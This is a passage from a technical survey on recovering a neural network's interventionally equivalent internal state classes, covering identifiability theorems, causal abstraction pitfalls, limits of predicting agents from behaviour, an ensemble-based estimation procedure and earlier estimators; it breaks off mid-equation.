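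Levine's five features in a plane have this guarantee only if one feature is active at a time. This case only requires any two of their directions to be independent, which they are. If two features can be active at once, any four directions must be independent, but a plane has at most two independent directions. Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual sparse autoencoders lack this guarantee, and that training the same autoencoder from different random starting points can give very different features.

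Whether $u$ and $v$ belong to the same interventional class depends only on what follows from each under every intervention, and those results are the same whichever explanation is right.

### Recovering variables by prediction

Learning to predict can sometimes recover the variables. LeJEPA is a training method that gives similar representations to related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, and keeps the representations in a standard Gaussian distribution so that they can't all become the same. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when it recovers the hidden variables of the world. They assume that these variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each changes between observations according to

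$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old value and the new one.

Any function of $z$ with average 0 and variance 1 can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts, which account for shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of its variance. Its correlation from one observation to the next is $w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots$, which is largest when the function is linear. If $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function has correlation 0.9, and one that is half linear and half quadratic has $0.45 + 0.405 = 0.855$. Training rewards high correlation, so the best representation is a linear function of the true variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that this representation equals the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. They also prove a converse, that among worlds whose variables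 are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones.

In simulations with up to 2,048 variables, a linear map from the learned representation explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance in the true variables. On images of a robot arm with two joints, the figure was 95 per cent when the joint angles followed the Gaussian process with high correlation. When the images came from an agent trained to reach targets, the map explained at most about 80 per cent for both joints, and with the shortest gaps between frames it recovered only one of them. In the opposite direction, a linear map from the true angles never explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in the representation. The agent's movements broke several assumptions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one. The lower figures also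 don't show that information was lost, because a representation can be a nonlinear distortion of the true angles and still have a different value for every state.

#### Adding actions

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend this theory to a system with actions, in which

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \text{noise}.$$

The learner sees the actions, but it sees the state $z_t$ only through an unknown invertible transformation, such as a camera image. The goal is to recover the state up to rotation, together with $A$ and $B$. Two conditions guarantee this.

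One condition is that $\lambda_{\min} > \lambda_{\max}^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the predictable shares of the variance in the most and least predictable directions of the state. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.85, the condition holds, because $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, it fails, and some nonlinear function of the first variable may be easier to predict than the second variable, so the learner could represent that function instead. In the experiments, recovery errors changed smoothly across the point where the condition stops holding.

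The other condition is that the actions vary even when the state is fixed. Suppose the state $z$ is a single number and the robot always sets its action $a$ equal to it. The average next state is then $0.7z$ whether $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0.2$ or $A = 0.2$ and $B = 0.5$. Logged behaviour can't distinguish these two models, however much of it there is. But if the robot did nothing ($a = 0$) when $z = 1$, the first model would predict an average next state of 0.5 and the second 0.2.

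A little random variation fixes this in principle but leaves the estimate fragile. Suppose the actions have standard deviation $\sigma$ around their usual value in each state. The wrong model's predictions above are off by 0.3 times the deviation, so their average squared error on the logged data is $0.09\sigma^2$. If $\sigma = 0.1$, that is only 0.0009. But if later actions have a standard deviation of 1, the error is 0.09, a hundred times larger. In general, the error can grow by a factor of $1/\sigma^2$. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that some predictors reach this factor, but not that all do. In their simulations, models trained without variation predicted the usual actions well and other actions badly, and plans based on these models ended far from their goals.

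Variation in the actions, a form of coverage, is needed to determine the interventional classes, because the response signatures are unknown without it. Predictability matters for learning coordinates, but a researcher who measures responses directly doesn't need it. The theorem recovers only the average next state, which isn't always enough to distinguish response signatures. For example, a push that always moves a box 10 centimetres has the same average effect as one that moves it 0 or 20 centimetres with equal probability, but their response signatures differ.

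#### From a rotation to separate variables

Further assumptions can remove the rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) models a world whose hidden states evolve differently under different actions, and proves that a method from the same family can recover each variable individually. It also notes that accurate prediction does not in general recover them.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) needs no linear or Gaussian assumptions, but each observation must be labeled with the kind of thing in it. In its example, the observations are pictures of sharks and turtles. Both live in the ocean, but only sharks are sleek predators and only turtles have shells. Comparing the two kinds separates "shell" from "ocean". It also separates "sleek" and "predator" as a pair from everything else, but splitting the pair requires other animals. With enough variety in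 the kinds, every concept that depends on the kind is identifiable, up to reordering the concepts and rescaling each one separately, possibly nonlinearly.

Interventions can also limit the ambiguity directly. Yang and colleagues prove that the hidden space is identifiable up to transformations that commute with every intervention, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Imagine a robot on a circular track that can move any distance clockwise. The theorem leaves the rotation of the robot's map undetermined, because rotating the map and then moving gives the same result as moving and then rotating the map. It rules out a mirror image, which would turn clockwise moves into anticlockwise ones. The theorem assumes that, for any two positions, some course of action would have different results. The interventional classes don't need this assumption, because positions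 that never differ in this way belong to the same class.

### Same responses, different mechanisms

*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a hidden context affects both which parts are connected and how each part behaves. In the retina, for example, a cell's type affects both its connections and its response to signals. The paper treats two models as equivalent if every available intervention gives the same distribution of measurements under both. This applies the idea behind interventional equivalence to whole models instead of internal states.

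Whether data can distinguish two computations depends on which interventions are available. For example, a device that computes $x(y + z)$ and one that computes $xy + xz$ give the same output for any inputs, so changing the inputs can't distinguish them. But the second device uses $x$ in two multiplications, and a researcher who can change it in only one of them will see a difference. If $x = 2$ and $y = z = 1$, both devices output 4. Changing $x$ to 3 in only the first multiplication makes the first device output 6 and the second output 5.

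Orujlu and colleagues reproduced this problem in a detailed simulation of a human retina. They blocked 40 per cent of the connections from light-sensitive cells to the next layer, and strengthened the rest to compensate. When they fixed the voltage of one light-sensitive cell, the original and altered retinas responded similarly, with an average difference of 0.044 on a standard measure. When they set all the working connections to the same strength, the difference rose to 0.131. Their theory predicts an increase, but they simulated only two patches of retina and didn't test whether the increase was statistically significant.

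In another test, they swapped the labels of two cell types along with their settings. As expected, the swap was not detectable in the recordings, because only the names had changed. The blocked connections are a more serious problem for a definition by outcomes, because the system had changed and the change was barely detectable with the first set of interventions.

They also prove that if a researcher can set and measure both the contexts and the values of the parts, detect the connections and try every relevant combination, the distribution of each part's responses is identifiable. Identifying the separate signals that a part combines also requires acting on individual connections or making further assumptions.

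### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to variables in an algorithm, requires a map from activations to those variables. Researchers usually restrict this alignment map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

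- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations at every layer.
- Every output can be produced by some activations at each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result requires only mild conditions. Because every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them. It can then make each transplant produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network does. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

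They tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, as in the example with shapes. When the maps were rotations, the algorithm fitted a small trained network less well in its third layer, which might suggest that the intermediate results are no longer there. With flexible maps, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer. It even reached more than 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. A different algorithm, which stores the first item, stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps weren't flexible enough.

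The other task was to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and their algorithm tracked only the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map, the fit was 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of its training, but a flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout. With rotations, the fit rose roughly as the model's ability did.

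Testing on held-out data provides some protection. The flexible maps worked on new sentences of the same kind, but not on sentences with names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues therefore think such studies should give more weight to generalisation, though they have no principled rule for how flexible a map may be.

This result mostly concerns naming interventional classes, because sorting states by their measured responses doesn't require fitting an alignment map. A Pythia model with random weights also has classes, but they group states by its useless answers and don't imply that it tracks who receives the mango. The problem returns if a researcher then matches the classes to an algorithm's variables with an arbitrarily flexible map.

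If the intervention set included arbitrary edits to activations, every state would be in a class of its own. For any two different states, some edit makes the network answer "yes" from one and "no" from the other, provided that the edit can depend on the state in any way. A useful intervention set therefore has to limit how complicated an edit can be, and the definition doesn't determine that limit.

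### What watching an agent leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer can use an AI system's past decisions to predict its behaviour in new conditions. They assume that the system has an internal model of the world, chooses whatever is best according to this model, and correctly predicts the effect of each of its decisions in the environment where it was trained. Even under these favourable assumptions, the system's past decisions may not determine what it would choose in new conditions.

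In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the data, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well under treatment 1, and half do well under treatment 0. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. It can't tell from the data how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was good.

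Treatment 1 could therefore work for between 40 and 100 per cent of the new patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree with all the data. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The system would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second, and an observer can't tell which model it has.

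Their theorem shows that, when the system has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a treatment if and only if its best possible result is worse than another's worst possible result. Ruling out a treatment is easier when the new conditions were already common. If 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, treatment 1 would work for at least 90 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 55 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the system wouldn't choose treatment 0.

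This result also affects a definition by outcomes. If the set includes an intervention that nobody has tried, the response to it is part of the signature, and existing data may not determine that response. The observer in the theorem can only watch, but a researcher with access to the system can present it with simulated patients who take both drugs and record what it chooses. That would establish what the system chooses, though not what would happen to real patients.

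Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a system regards its decisions as harmful or fair. Judging harm requires comparing what happened to a patient with what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, and nobody observes both. Two internal models can therefore produce the same decisions in every trial but different judgements of harm. If researchers record only decisions, both models give the same response signatures, and no trial can check whether a class named "believes the treatment is harmless" is named correctly. Researchers can also ask the system and record its answer as an outcome. The answer may distinguish the two models, but the system's decisions can't confirm that the answer is sincere.

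## Estimating the classes with an ensemble of predictors

Internal states in a large network seldom recur exactly, so most of the probabilities in a response signature have to come from trials on other, similar states. A predictor is an auxiliary model that estimates these probabilities. It takes any internal state and intervention and outputs a distribution over outcomes, even when it has almost no relevant data. An ensemble is a set of predictors trained separately. The spread of their outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty and can reveal some of the cases where relevant data are scarce.

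No published method seems to combine the interventional definition with an ensemble. Churilov's theorem concerns exact probabilities. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues relate prediction error to recovering a whole signature, but they don't use disagreement between predictors. The procedure has to be assembled from published parts, and there are no results yet for the combination.

### The procedure

1. Run the subject network in many situations. In each one, save the internal state, choose an intervention at random, carry it out and record the outcome. The random choice prevents confounding and provides coverage, which Yang and colleagues require before anyone reads a log as a record of effects. Set aside some of the trials, including every trial of a few interventions.
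2. Draw a new data set of the same size from the remaining trials, with replacement. Some trials will appear several times, and about 37 per cent won't appear at all. Train a predictor on this data set from random starting weights, then repeat the step for each member of the ensemble. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced this kind of resampling in the 1990s under the name "bagging". If the trials come from long runs, resample whole runs, because neighbouring states are nearly copies of each other.
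3. Compute each state's response signature under each predictor.
4. For each pair of states, measure the distance between their signatures separately under each predictor.
5. Merge two states if the ensemble shows that their responses to every intervention are closer than a margin fixed in advance.
6. Split them if it shows that their responses to at least one intervention are further apart than the margin.
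7. Leave all other pairs undecided, and spend the next trials on them.
8. Check the classes against the trials set aside.

The rules for merging and splitting come from reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Dean and Givan with an algorithm that clusters states whose rewards and transition probabilities agree within a tolerance. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) describes two early methods for judging from data whether a distinction matters. McCallum's method (1996) merges states that have the same best action and the same value for that action. Jong and Stone's method (2005) uses statistical hypothesis tests.

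Closeness within a margin isn't transitive, so a researcher should merge a group of states only if every pair in it passes the closeness test. A state that matches two clearly different states stays undecided. Wang adds that states that match within a tolerance may no longer match after the next action, even when exactly matching states would, so it is worth testing whether a class, an action and an outcome together determine the next class, as they should if the classes are to support updating.

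Comparing all pairs of states soon takes a lot of computation. The 800 states of the robot's network with brightness levels form 319,600 pairs. Brodu's software for finding causal states can instead compare each state with the average signature of each class found so far. With eight classes, that takes about 6,400 comparisons per pass. The result can depend on the order of the data, so he recommends shuffling the data and making several passes. His alternative links every matching pair and treats each connected group as a class. The result then doesn't depend on the order, but one wrong link can join two classes.

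The last step involves two checks. The first repeats the old interventions in new trials to test whether the estimates are right. If two merged states respond differently to a push that was already in the intervention set, the procedure was wrong to merge them. The second check uses a new intervention to test whether the set was large enough. If the researcher brings in a magnet and a class splits, the set was too small, but the old classes were still correct for that set. The predictors can predict the result of a new intervention only if they receive a description they can extrapolate from, such as the direction and force of a push, rather than just a number for each intervention.

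### Why the predictors' signatures are comparable

The coordinates of each predictor's hidden layers depend on its starting weights. Suppose two predictors both distinguish light boxes from heavy ones. One has a neuron with activation $+1$ for light and $-1$ for heavy, and the corresponding neuron in the other has the signs reversed. Averaging the two activations gives 0 for both kinds of box, so the average loses the distinction. Ambiguous coordinates also affect edits. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the same edit to an extracted concept can then mean different edits to the network's features.

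The probability that the box moves after a push has the same meaning in every predictor. A signature is a list of such probabilities, so researchers can compare and average signatures without aligning the predictors' hidden layers. They only need to use the same interventions and record outcomes in the same way for every predictor.

The predictors can even differ in size. Wang proves a related point by attaching to a learning system a second system that none of the recorded responses depends on. The combined system can be arbitrarily large, but its classes are unchanged. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a system for playing unfamiliar puzzle games, similarly points out that no sequence of moves can distinguish two internal implementations that always have the same consequences. Accurate predictors all preserve the distinctions between classes, by the earlier argument about rival labellings,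 but they may therefore have nothing else in common internally.

#### Choosing a distance

If an outcome either happens or doesn't, the obvious distance is the difference between its two probabilities. For more than two outcomes, one can add up the absolute differences and halve the total, which gives the largest difference in the probability of any event. Let $\hat{P}_m(y \mid do(i), h)$ be the probability that predictor $m$ assigns to outcome $y$. The distance between two states under that predictor is then

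$$d_m(h, h') = \max_{i \in I} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| \hat{P}_m(y \mid do(i), h) - \hat{P}_m(y \mid do(i), h') \right|.$$

Taking the maximum over interventions is important because an average can hide a real difference. If two states differ by 0.7 on one intervention and agree on 99 others, their average difference is only 0.007.

This distance is poor for measured quantities. If the outcome is how far the box moves, 10 centimetres and 11 centimetres count as entirely different outcomes, just like 10 centimetres and 10 metres. The kernel method of Brodu and Crutchfield handles this with a function $k(a, b)$ that is 1 when two outcomes are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For two sets of outcomes $A$ and $B$, the squared distance is

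$$D^2 = \overline{k(a, a')} + \overline{k(b, b')} - 2\,\overline{k(a, b)},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of outcomes. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, $D$ is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

For example, suppose one push always moves the box 10 centimetres and another moves it 0 or 20 centimetres with equal probability. If $k(a, b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2\xi^2}$ and the width $\xi$ is 10 centimetres, the three averages are 1, 0.568 and 0.607, so $D^2$ is about 0.35 and the two pushes are clearly different. If $\xi$ is 10 metres, $D^2$ is less than a hundred-millionth, and no realistic experiment would detect the difference. The researcher therefore has to choose a width that suits the differences that matter.

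### Five predictors and one push

Suppose that a push is the only intervention, the margin is 0.1, and five predictors give the following probabilities that the box will move.

| State | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Compared with state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, 0.91, 0.90, 0.87, 0.92 | 0.896 | 0.021 | – |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.86, 0.93, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.896 | 0.025 | Merge |
| 3 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.19, 0.20 | 0.208 | 0.028 | Split |
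| 4 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.255 | Undecided |

Subtracting each predictor's output for state 2 from its output for state 1 gives $-0.02$, $0.05$, $-0.03$, $-0.02$ and $0.02$, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.034. Keeping the signs helps because the absolute differences average 0.028, which would suggest a small gap between two states whose mean predictions are identical. With many interventions, the largest of these accidental gaps could be considerable.

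The standard deviation across resampled data sets is a rough estimate of how uncertain the difference is. Dividing it by $\sqrt{5}$, as one would for the average of five independent experiments, would be wrong because the five predictors share one set of trials. Training fifty more would give a better estimate of the spread but no more evidence about the boxes. Allowing for the small number of predictors, a 90 per cent interval extends about 2.13 standard deviations either way, which for the difference between states 1 and 2 is from about $-0.07$ to $0.07$. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the states merge.

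For states 1 and 3, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.61 to 0.76, which is entirely outside the margin, so the states belong to different classes. For states 1 and 4, the five differences are 0.58, 0.01, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.52, and the interval runs from about $-0.25$ to $0.84$. State 4 is too uncertain to compare with either state 1 or state 3. The four states therefore form either two classes or three, depending on where state 4 belongs. If the researcher can restore state 4, ten direct pushes would distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.2. Six or more moves would indicate 0.9 and fewer would indicate 0.2, with less than a 1 per cent chance of error either way.

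#### No difference found is not equality

An ordinary significance test assumes that two states respond alike and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. The test would not separate states 1 and 4, because their interval contains zero. But the interval also contains 0.8, so this result does not justify concluding that the states are equal. A researcher who merges all states the test fails to separate will therefore get fewer classes with less data.

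The merging rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because it merges two states only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine is equivalent to the original. With little data the interval is wide, so the rule leaves the pair undecided. However, the rule can only establish equivalence to within the chosen margin. States 1 and 2 are equivalent to within 0.1, but a researcher who needed to know whether they agreed to within 0.01 would have to leave them undecided.

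The margin is easy to abuse, since a slightly larger or smaller one may give a more appealing set of classes. Wang set a good example in his experiments on language models by fixing the thresholds beforehand and keeping them when some results were negative.

#### Randomness and disagreement

A prediction of 0.60 can be uncertain for two reasons. The push may have a random result, or the predictors may not know how likely it is to succeed. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, they add up exactly. If $p_m$ is the prediction of the $m$th of $M$ predictors and $\bar{p}$ is the mean prediction,

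$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1 - p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2.$$

The left-hand side is the total variance of the outcome under the ensemble. On the right, the first sum is the predictors' average estimate of the push's randomness, and the second is their disagreement.

For state 4, the total of 0.240 consists of 0.188 for randomness and 0.052 for disagreement. The medium-weight box moves with probability 0.55. If all five predictors give exactly 0.55, the total is 0.2475, slightly more than for state 4, but none of it is disagreement. The medium box therefore belongs in its own class, even though no number of trials would make the result of its next push predictable. More trials would reduce the disagreement about state 4.

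The randomness term is only an estimate. If state 4 turned out to be an ordinary light box, its true randomness would be $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, about half the ensemble's estimate.

### When the predictors agree and are wrong

A similar identity shows what disagreement can't measure. If $p$ is the true probability,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - p)^2 = (\bar{p} - p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2.$$

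The left-hand side is the predictors' average squared error. Their disagreement is only the last term. The other term is the error they share, which we cannot detect by comparing them.

In the extreme case of Cheryl's diary, five predictors trained on resampled copies would all put the probability of a migraine after a banana near 0.65, because none of the copies records her potassium deficiency. If a friend handed her a banana, the probability would be 0.26, so the predictors would agree closely and all be wrong. Randomising the interventions removes this error, but it doesn't help with kinds of state that never appeared in the trials, or with mistakes that all the predictors make because they have the same design. Varying the design helps only if the new designs make different mistakes.

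The researcher therefore has to measure how well disagreement predicts error for the network being studied. One way is to sort the held-out trials by how much the predictors disagree and see whether predictions are worse where disagreement is greater. Measuring this properly takes repeated trials, or several interventions, from the same restored state, because comparing the average prediction with the overall frequency in each group can miss large errors. If half the boxes are light and half heavy, a predictor that always answers 0.55 can match the overall frequency exactly while being wrong by 0.35 about every box.

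*Two Actions from One State* (2026) describes a check of this second kind on three models that predict the effects of an agent's movements. From each of 500 held-out positions, the experimenters tried twelve pushes of equal size in different directions, and also no push. They compared the results of opposite pushes to measure how strongly the agent responds along each axis. They then scored each model on 82 test positions by its squared error in predicting this response, relative to the response's true squared size. The models' median errors were 0.087, 0.142 and 0.189.

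Part of that error came from converting each model's internal representation into a position. The same calculation still gave errors between 0.04 and 0.09 when it used measured outcomes instead of predictions. The model with the lowest overall error was best in only two of the environment's zones, and another model was best in two others. A predictor validated in one region may therefore predict poorly in another. The experiment compared separate models but didn't test whether disagreement between them would have identified the bad predictions.

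#### Averages that hide a difference

Two very different states can have the same mean prediction. State 4 has a mean of 0.60, and so does a state for which all five predictors give 0.60. If a push moves each box with probability either 0.9 or 0.2, no box has a true response of 0.60. The procedure therefore compares states within each predictor before combining the results.

*ACTIVA* (2025) presents a method that learns to estimate the effects of interventions from passive observations, and analyses what such averages mean. When several causal models fit the same observations and all predict the same result for an intervention, the method's ideal output is that result, even if the models differ in other ways. If their predictions differ, the ideal output is a mixture of them, weighted by how often each model occurs in the simulated training data. In Cheryl's case, a model in which bananas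 cause the migraines predicts 0.65, and one in which the hidden deficiency causes both predicts 0.26. With equal weights the mixture is about 0.46, which is wrong under either model.

A single predictor can also average over states. Most predictors vary smoothly with their input, so if a few heavy boxes have internal states close to those of many light ones, the predictor may assign them all nearly the same probability. Every member of the ensemble is likely to do the same. A more flexible predictor can follow sharper boundaries, but it needs more data near them.

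#### Predictors that do the network's work

A very flexible predictor can introduce concepts that the subject network hasn't learned. Suppose that an early layer of the robot's network holds a nearly complete image of the box, and that heavy boxes leave a faint dent in the carpet. The predictor, trained on the results of pushes, may learn to find the dent and infer the weight. The classes will then separate light boxes from heavy ones, although the subject network never detects dents. This partition correctly describes what can be inferred about the world from the internal states, but the concept of weight came from the predictor.

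The most direct remedy is to record the subject network's own outputs instead of events in the world. A distinction that never affects those outputs can't split a class, however accurate the predictor is. The conclusion then covers only the tasks tried, and the network may use a distinction in some other task.

Another remedy is to train the same kind of ensemble, as a control, on the raw input or on the internal states of a copy of the network with random weights. If the same classes appear, the predictors could have found them without anything the network learned. The network may still have the concept, since it may compute and use something that an outside model could also compute. Restricting the predictors to simple functions is a weaker remedy, because it would also hide real distinctions. A linear predictor, for instance, would miss the class of states in which exactly one of two switches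 is up.

#### Training for disagreement

Ordinary training does not make the predictors differ on cases unlike those in the data. Suppose every red box in the trials was heavy and every blue one light. If colour is easier to read from the internal states than weight, all five predictors will probably rely on colour. They will then agree about a light red box, but they may all be wrong.

One can instead train the ensemble to fit the recorded trials while disagreeing about a separate collection of states and interventions whose outcomes are unknown. In symbols, training minimises

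$$\sum_m \text{error}_m - \lambda \times \text{disagreement},$$

where $\text{error}_m$ comes from the recorded trials, the disagreement comes from the unknown cases, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disagreement counts. One predictor may now rely on colour and another on weight, since both fit the trials equally well. Their opposite predictions about a light red box show the researcher which box to build next.

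This works only if the unknown cases include something like a light red box, and if the internal states still encode the box's weight separately from its colour. Flexible predictors can also disagree for no good reason, because the data don't rule out arbitrary predictions, such as that light red boxes never move on a Tuesday. The amount of disagreement then depends on $\lambda$ and on how flexible the predictors are, so it no longer estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. A researcher can use such an ensemble to choose experiments, but needs an ordinary ensemble or direct trials to compute the intervals used to decide whether to merge two states.

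### What earlier estimators recovered

Researchers have estimated such classes from data for decades, mostly for processes without actions, and always at the risk of merging or splitting the classes too much. Brodu tested his algorithm on the Even Process, a standard benchmark that produces strings of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come in blocks of even length. The process has two causal states. In one, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A 1 leads to the other state, where the next symbol must be another 1 to complete the pair.

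The algorithm counts which symbols follow each string of a fixed length, uses a chi-squared test to compare the resulting distributions, and clusters strings whose distributions match. If adding the same symbol to two strings in one class leads to different classes, the algorithm treats this as an inconsistency and splits the original class. One misplaced string could cause a series of false splits, so the algorithm ignores inconsistencies that affect fewer than about 5 per cent of the transitions.

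With 100,000 observations and strings of ten symbols, it recovered both states and their transitions. It also found an extra class containing a single string, ten 1s in a row. That string doesn't show whether the current block has an odd or even number of 1s so far, and the next symbol is 0 a third of the time. The class correctly describes what can be inferred from ten symbols, but it would disappear if the observer could see further back. In a network, an internal state that has lost part of its history can produce an extra class for the same reason.

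Brodu also compared his algorithm with Causal State Splitting Reconstruction, an established method that starts with short strings and splits classes as the strings get longer. Over 50 trials at each setting, both methods found the right number of classes when they had enough data for the string length. With too little data, the older method split the classes too finely, while Brodu's merged them. Brodu's method was correct over a wider range of string lengths. Neither method has an undecided category, so when data is short they return a wrong number of classes.

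Brodu and Crutchfield's kernel method recovered the same two states from 30,000 samples, along with the extra class, which made up about 3 per cent of the data. The expected share is $1/2^5$, because ten 1s in a row require five successive choices of 1. They also tested it on a process with three hidden states and infinitely many causal states, which form a fractal pattern of triangles within triangles. With 25,000 samples, the method correctly found that two coordinates were enough to describe the pattern, and it recovered the largest triangles. The finer ones would have needed more data because they correspond to rarer states. Neither process involved actions, so applying the method to a network would require estimating a separate outcome distribution for each intervention.

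#### Recurrent networks

In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), Zhang, Lipton and colleagues added actions and neural networks. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward from the history and the next action. They clustered the network's internal states, using the smallest number of clusters that still allowed good predictions of the next observation. An agent learned to act using either the original internal states or the cluster labels.

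In the simplest tests, the agent had to fetch a key and then go through a door on a small grid. It couldn't see whether it was holding the key, so it had to remember. It lost 0.1 points for each step and gained 0.5 for the key and 1 for the door. The table gives the average scores in two layouts.

| What the agent received | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | −9.46 | −9.48 |
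| Internal states of the recurrent network | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cluster labels | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| True state, including the key | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The learning agent did badly with the cluster labels in the second layout, but a planning program that searched for the shortest route between clusters scored 0.30 there. The clusters had therefore preserved the information the task required, and the agent had failed to use it. These scores are indirect evidence about the classes, because a partition can be finer than necessary and still support good decisions.

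Judging the clusters by the next observation may also fail to separate states with the key from states without it, because the next observation is usually the same in both cases until the agent reaches the door. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues argue that training on single steps is enough if it covers every step of the recorded episodes. This is plausible for the recurrent network, which has to remember the key to predict what happens at the door, but it doesn't follow for the cluster labels, which had to predict only one step.

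They dropped the clustering in more complex environments because they found it unstable. In seven of ten Atari games in which the screen went blank half the time, agents using the unclustered states had higher average scores than agents using either of two other methods for handling missing information. In most of those seven games, their 95 per cent intervals overlapped with the runner-up's. The Atari results support learning by prediction but provide little evidence about finding discrete classes. The study also used one predictor at a time, so it had no measure of which clusters were doubtful.

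#### Distances that include the future

The same study draws on bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states behave both now and later. For a system with rewards, the distance satisfies

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \left[ (1 - \gamma)\,|r(s_1, a) - r(s_2, a)| + \gamma\, W_d(s_1, s_2; a) \right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later differences, and $W_d$ is the distance between the distributions of next states, measured with $d$ itself.

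Pressing the button on the coin machine that pays immediately earns one coin and leaves an empty machine. Pressing the button on the other coin machine earns nothing and leaves a machine that will pay on the next press. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between a machine that will pay on the next press and an empty one is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. The distance between the two original machines is therefore $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, although each pays one coin in total.

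According to *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026), later methods either train a network so that distances between its internal representations match this metric, or learn the exact relation directly. Those methods compare states under single actions, whereas the paper compares them under skills, which are longer courses of action, so its intervention set differs.

#### Predicting the action

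In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) predict actions instead of future observations. Given an observation and a later one, their method predicts the first action the agent took between them. It encodes each observation with a small set of discrete codes, which discourages it from keeping information that doesn't help predict the action. Changes in the lighting don't reveal what the agent did, so the codes can ignore them. The method can therefore discard the lighting without first modeling it, whereas a predictor of future images would have to model it first.

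They report that the codes matched the true states almost exactly for a robot arm with changing light and background, an agent in a maze with other agents, and an agent in a simulated house. Many of the experiments needed only a few thousand interactions. The method's guarantee assumes that the part of the world the agent controls is deterministic, that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps, and that irrelevant events never interact with that part of the world. It also assumes that the actions in the data don't depend on those events.

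The resulting classes can be coarser than the interventional ones. A box's colour doesn't change when the robot acts and doesn't affect what the robot can do with the box, so this method would discard colour. The interventional classes distinguish red boxes from blue ones as long as looking is one of the available actions.

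## Tests on trained networks

Researchers who estimate the classes of an ordinary trained network have no correct classes to check their estimates against. Several groups have therefore trained networks on artificial processes whose correct classes they could calculate beforehand.

### Networks whose correct classes are known

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate how probable each state is. This probability distribution is the observer's belief state.

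Let the row vector $\eta$ be the current belief state, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves to state $j$ when it is in state $i$. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

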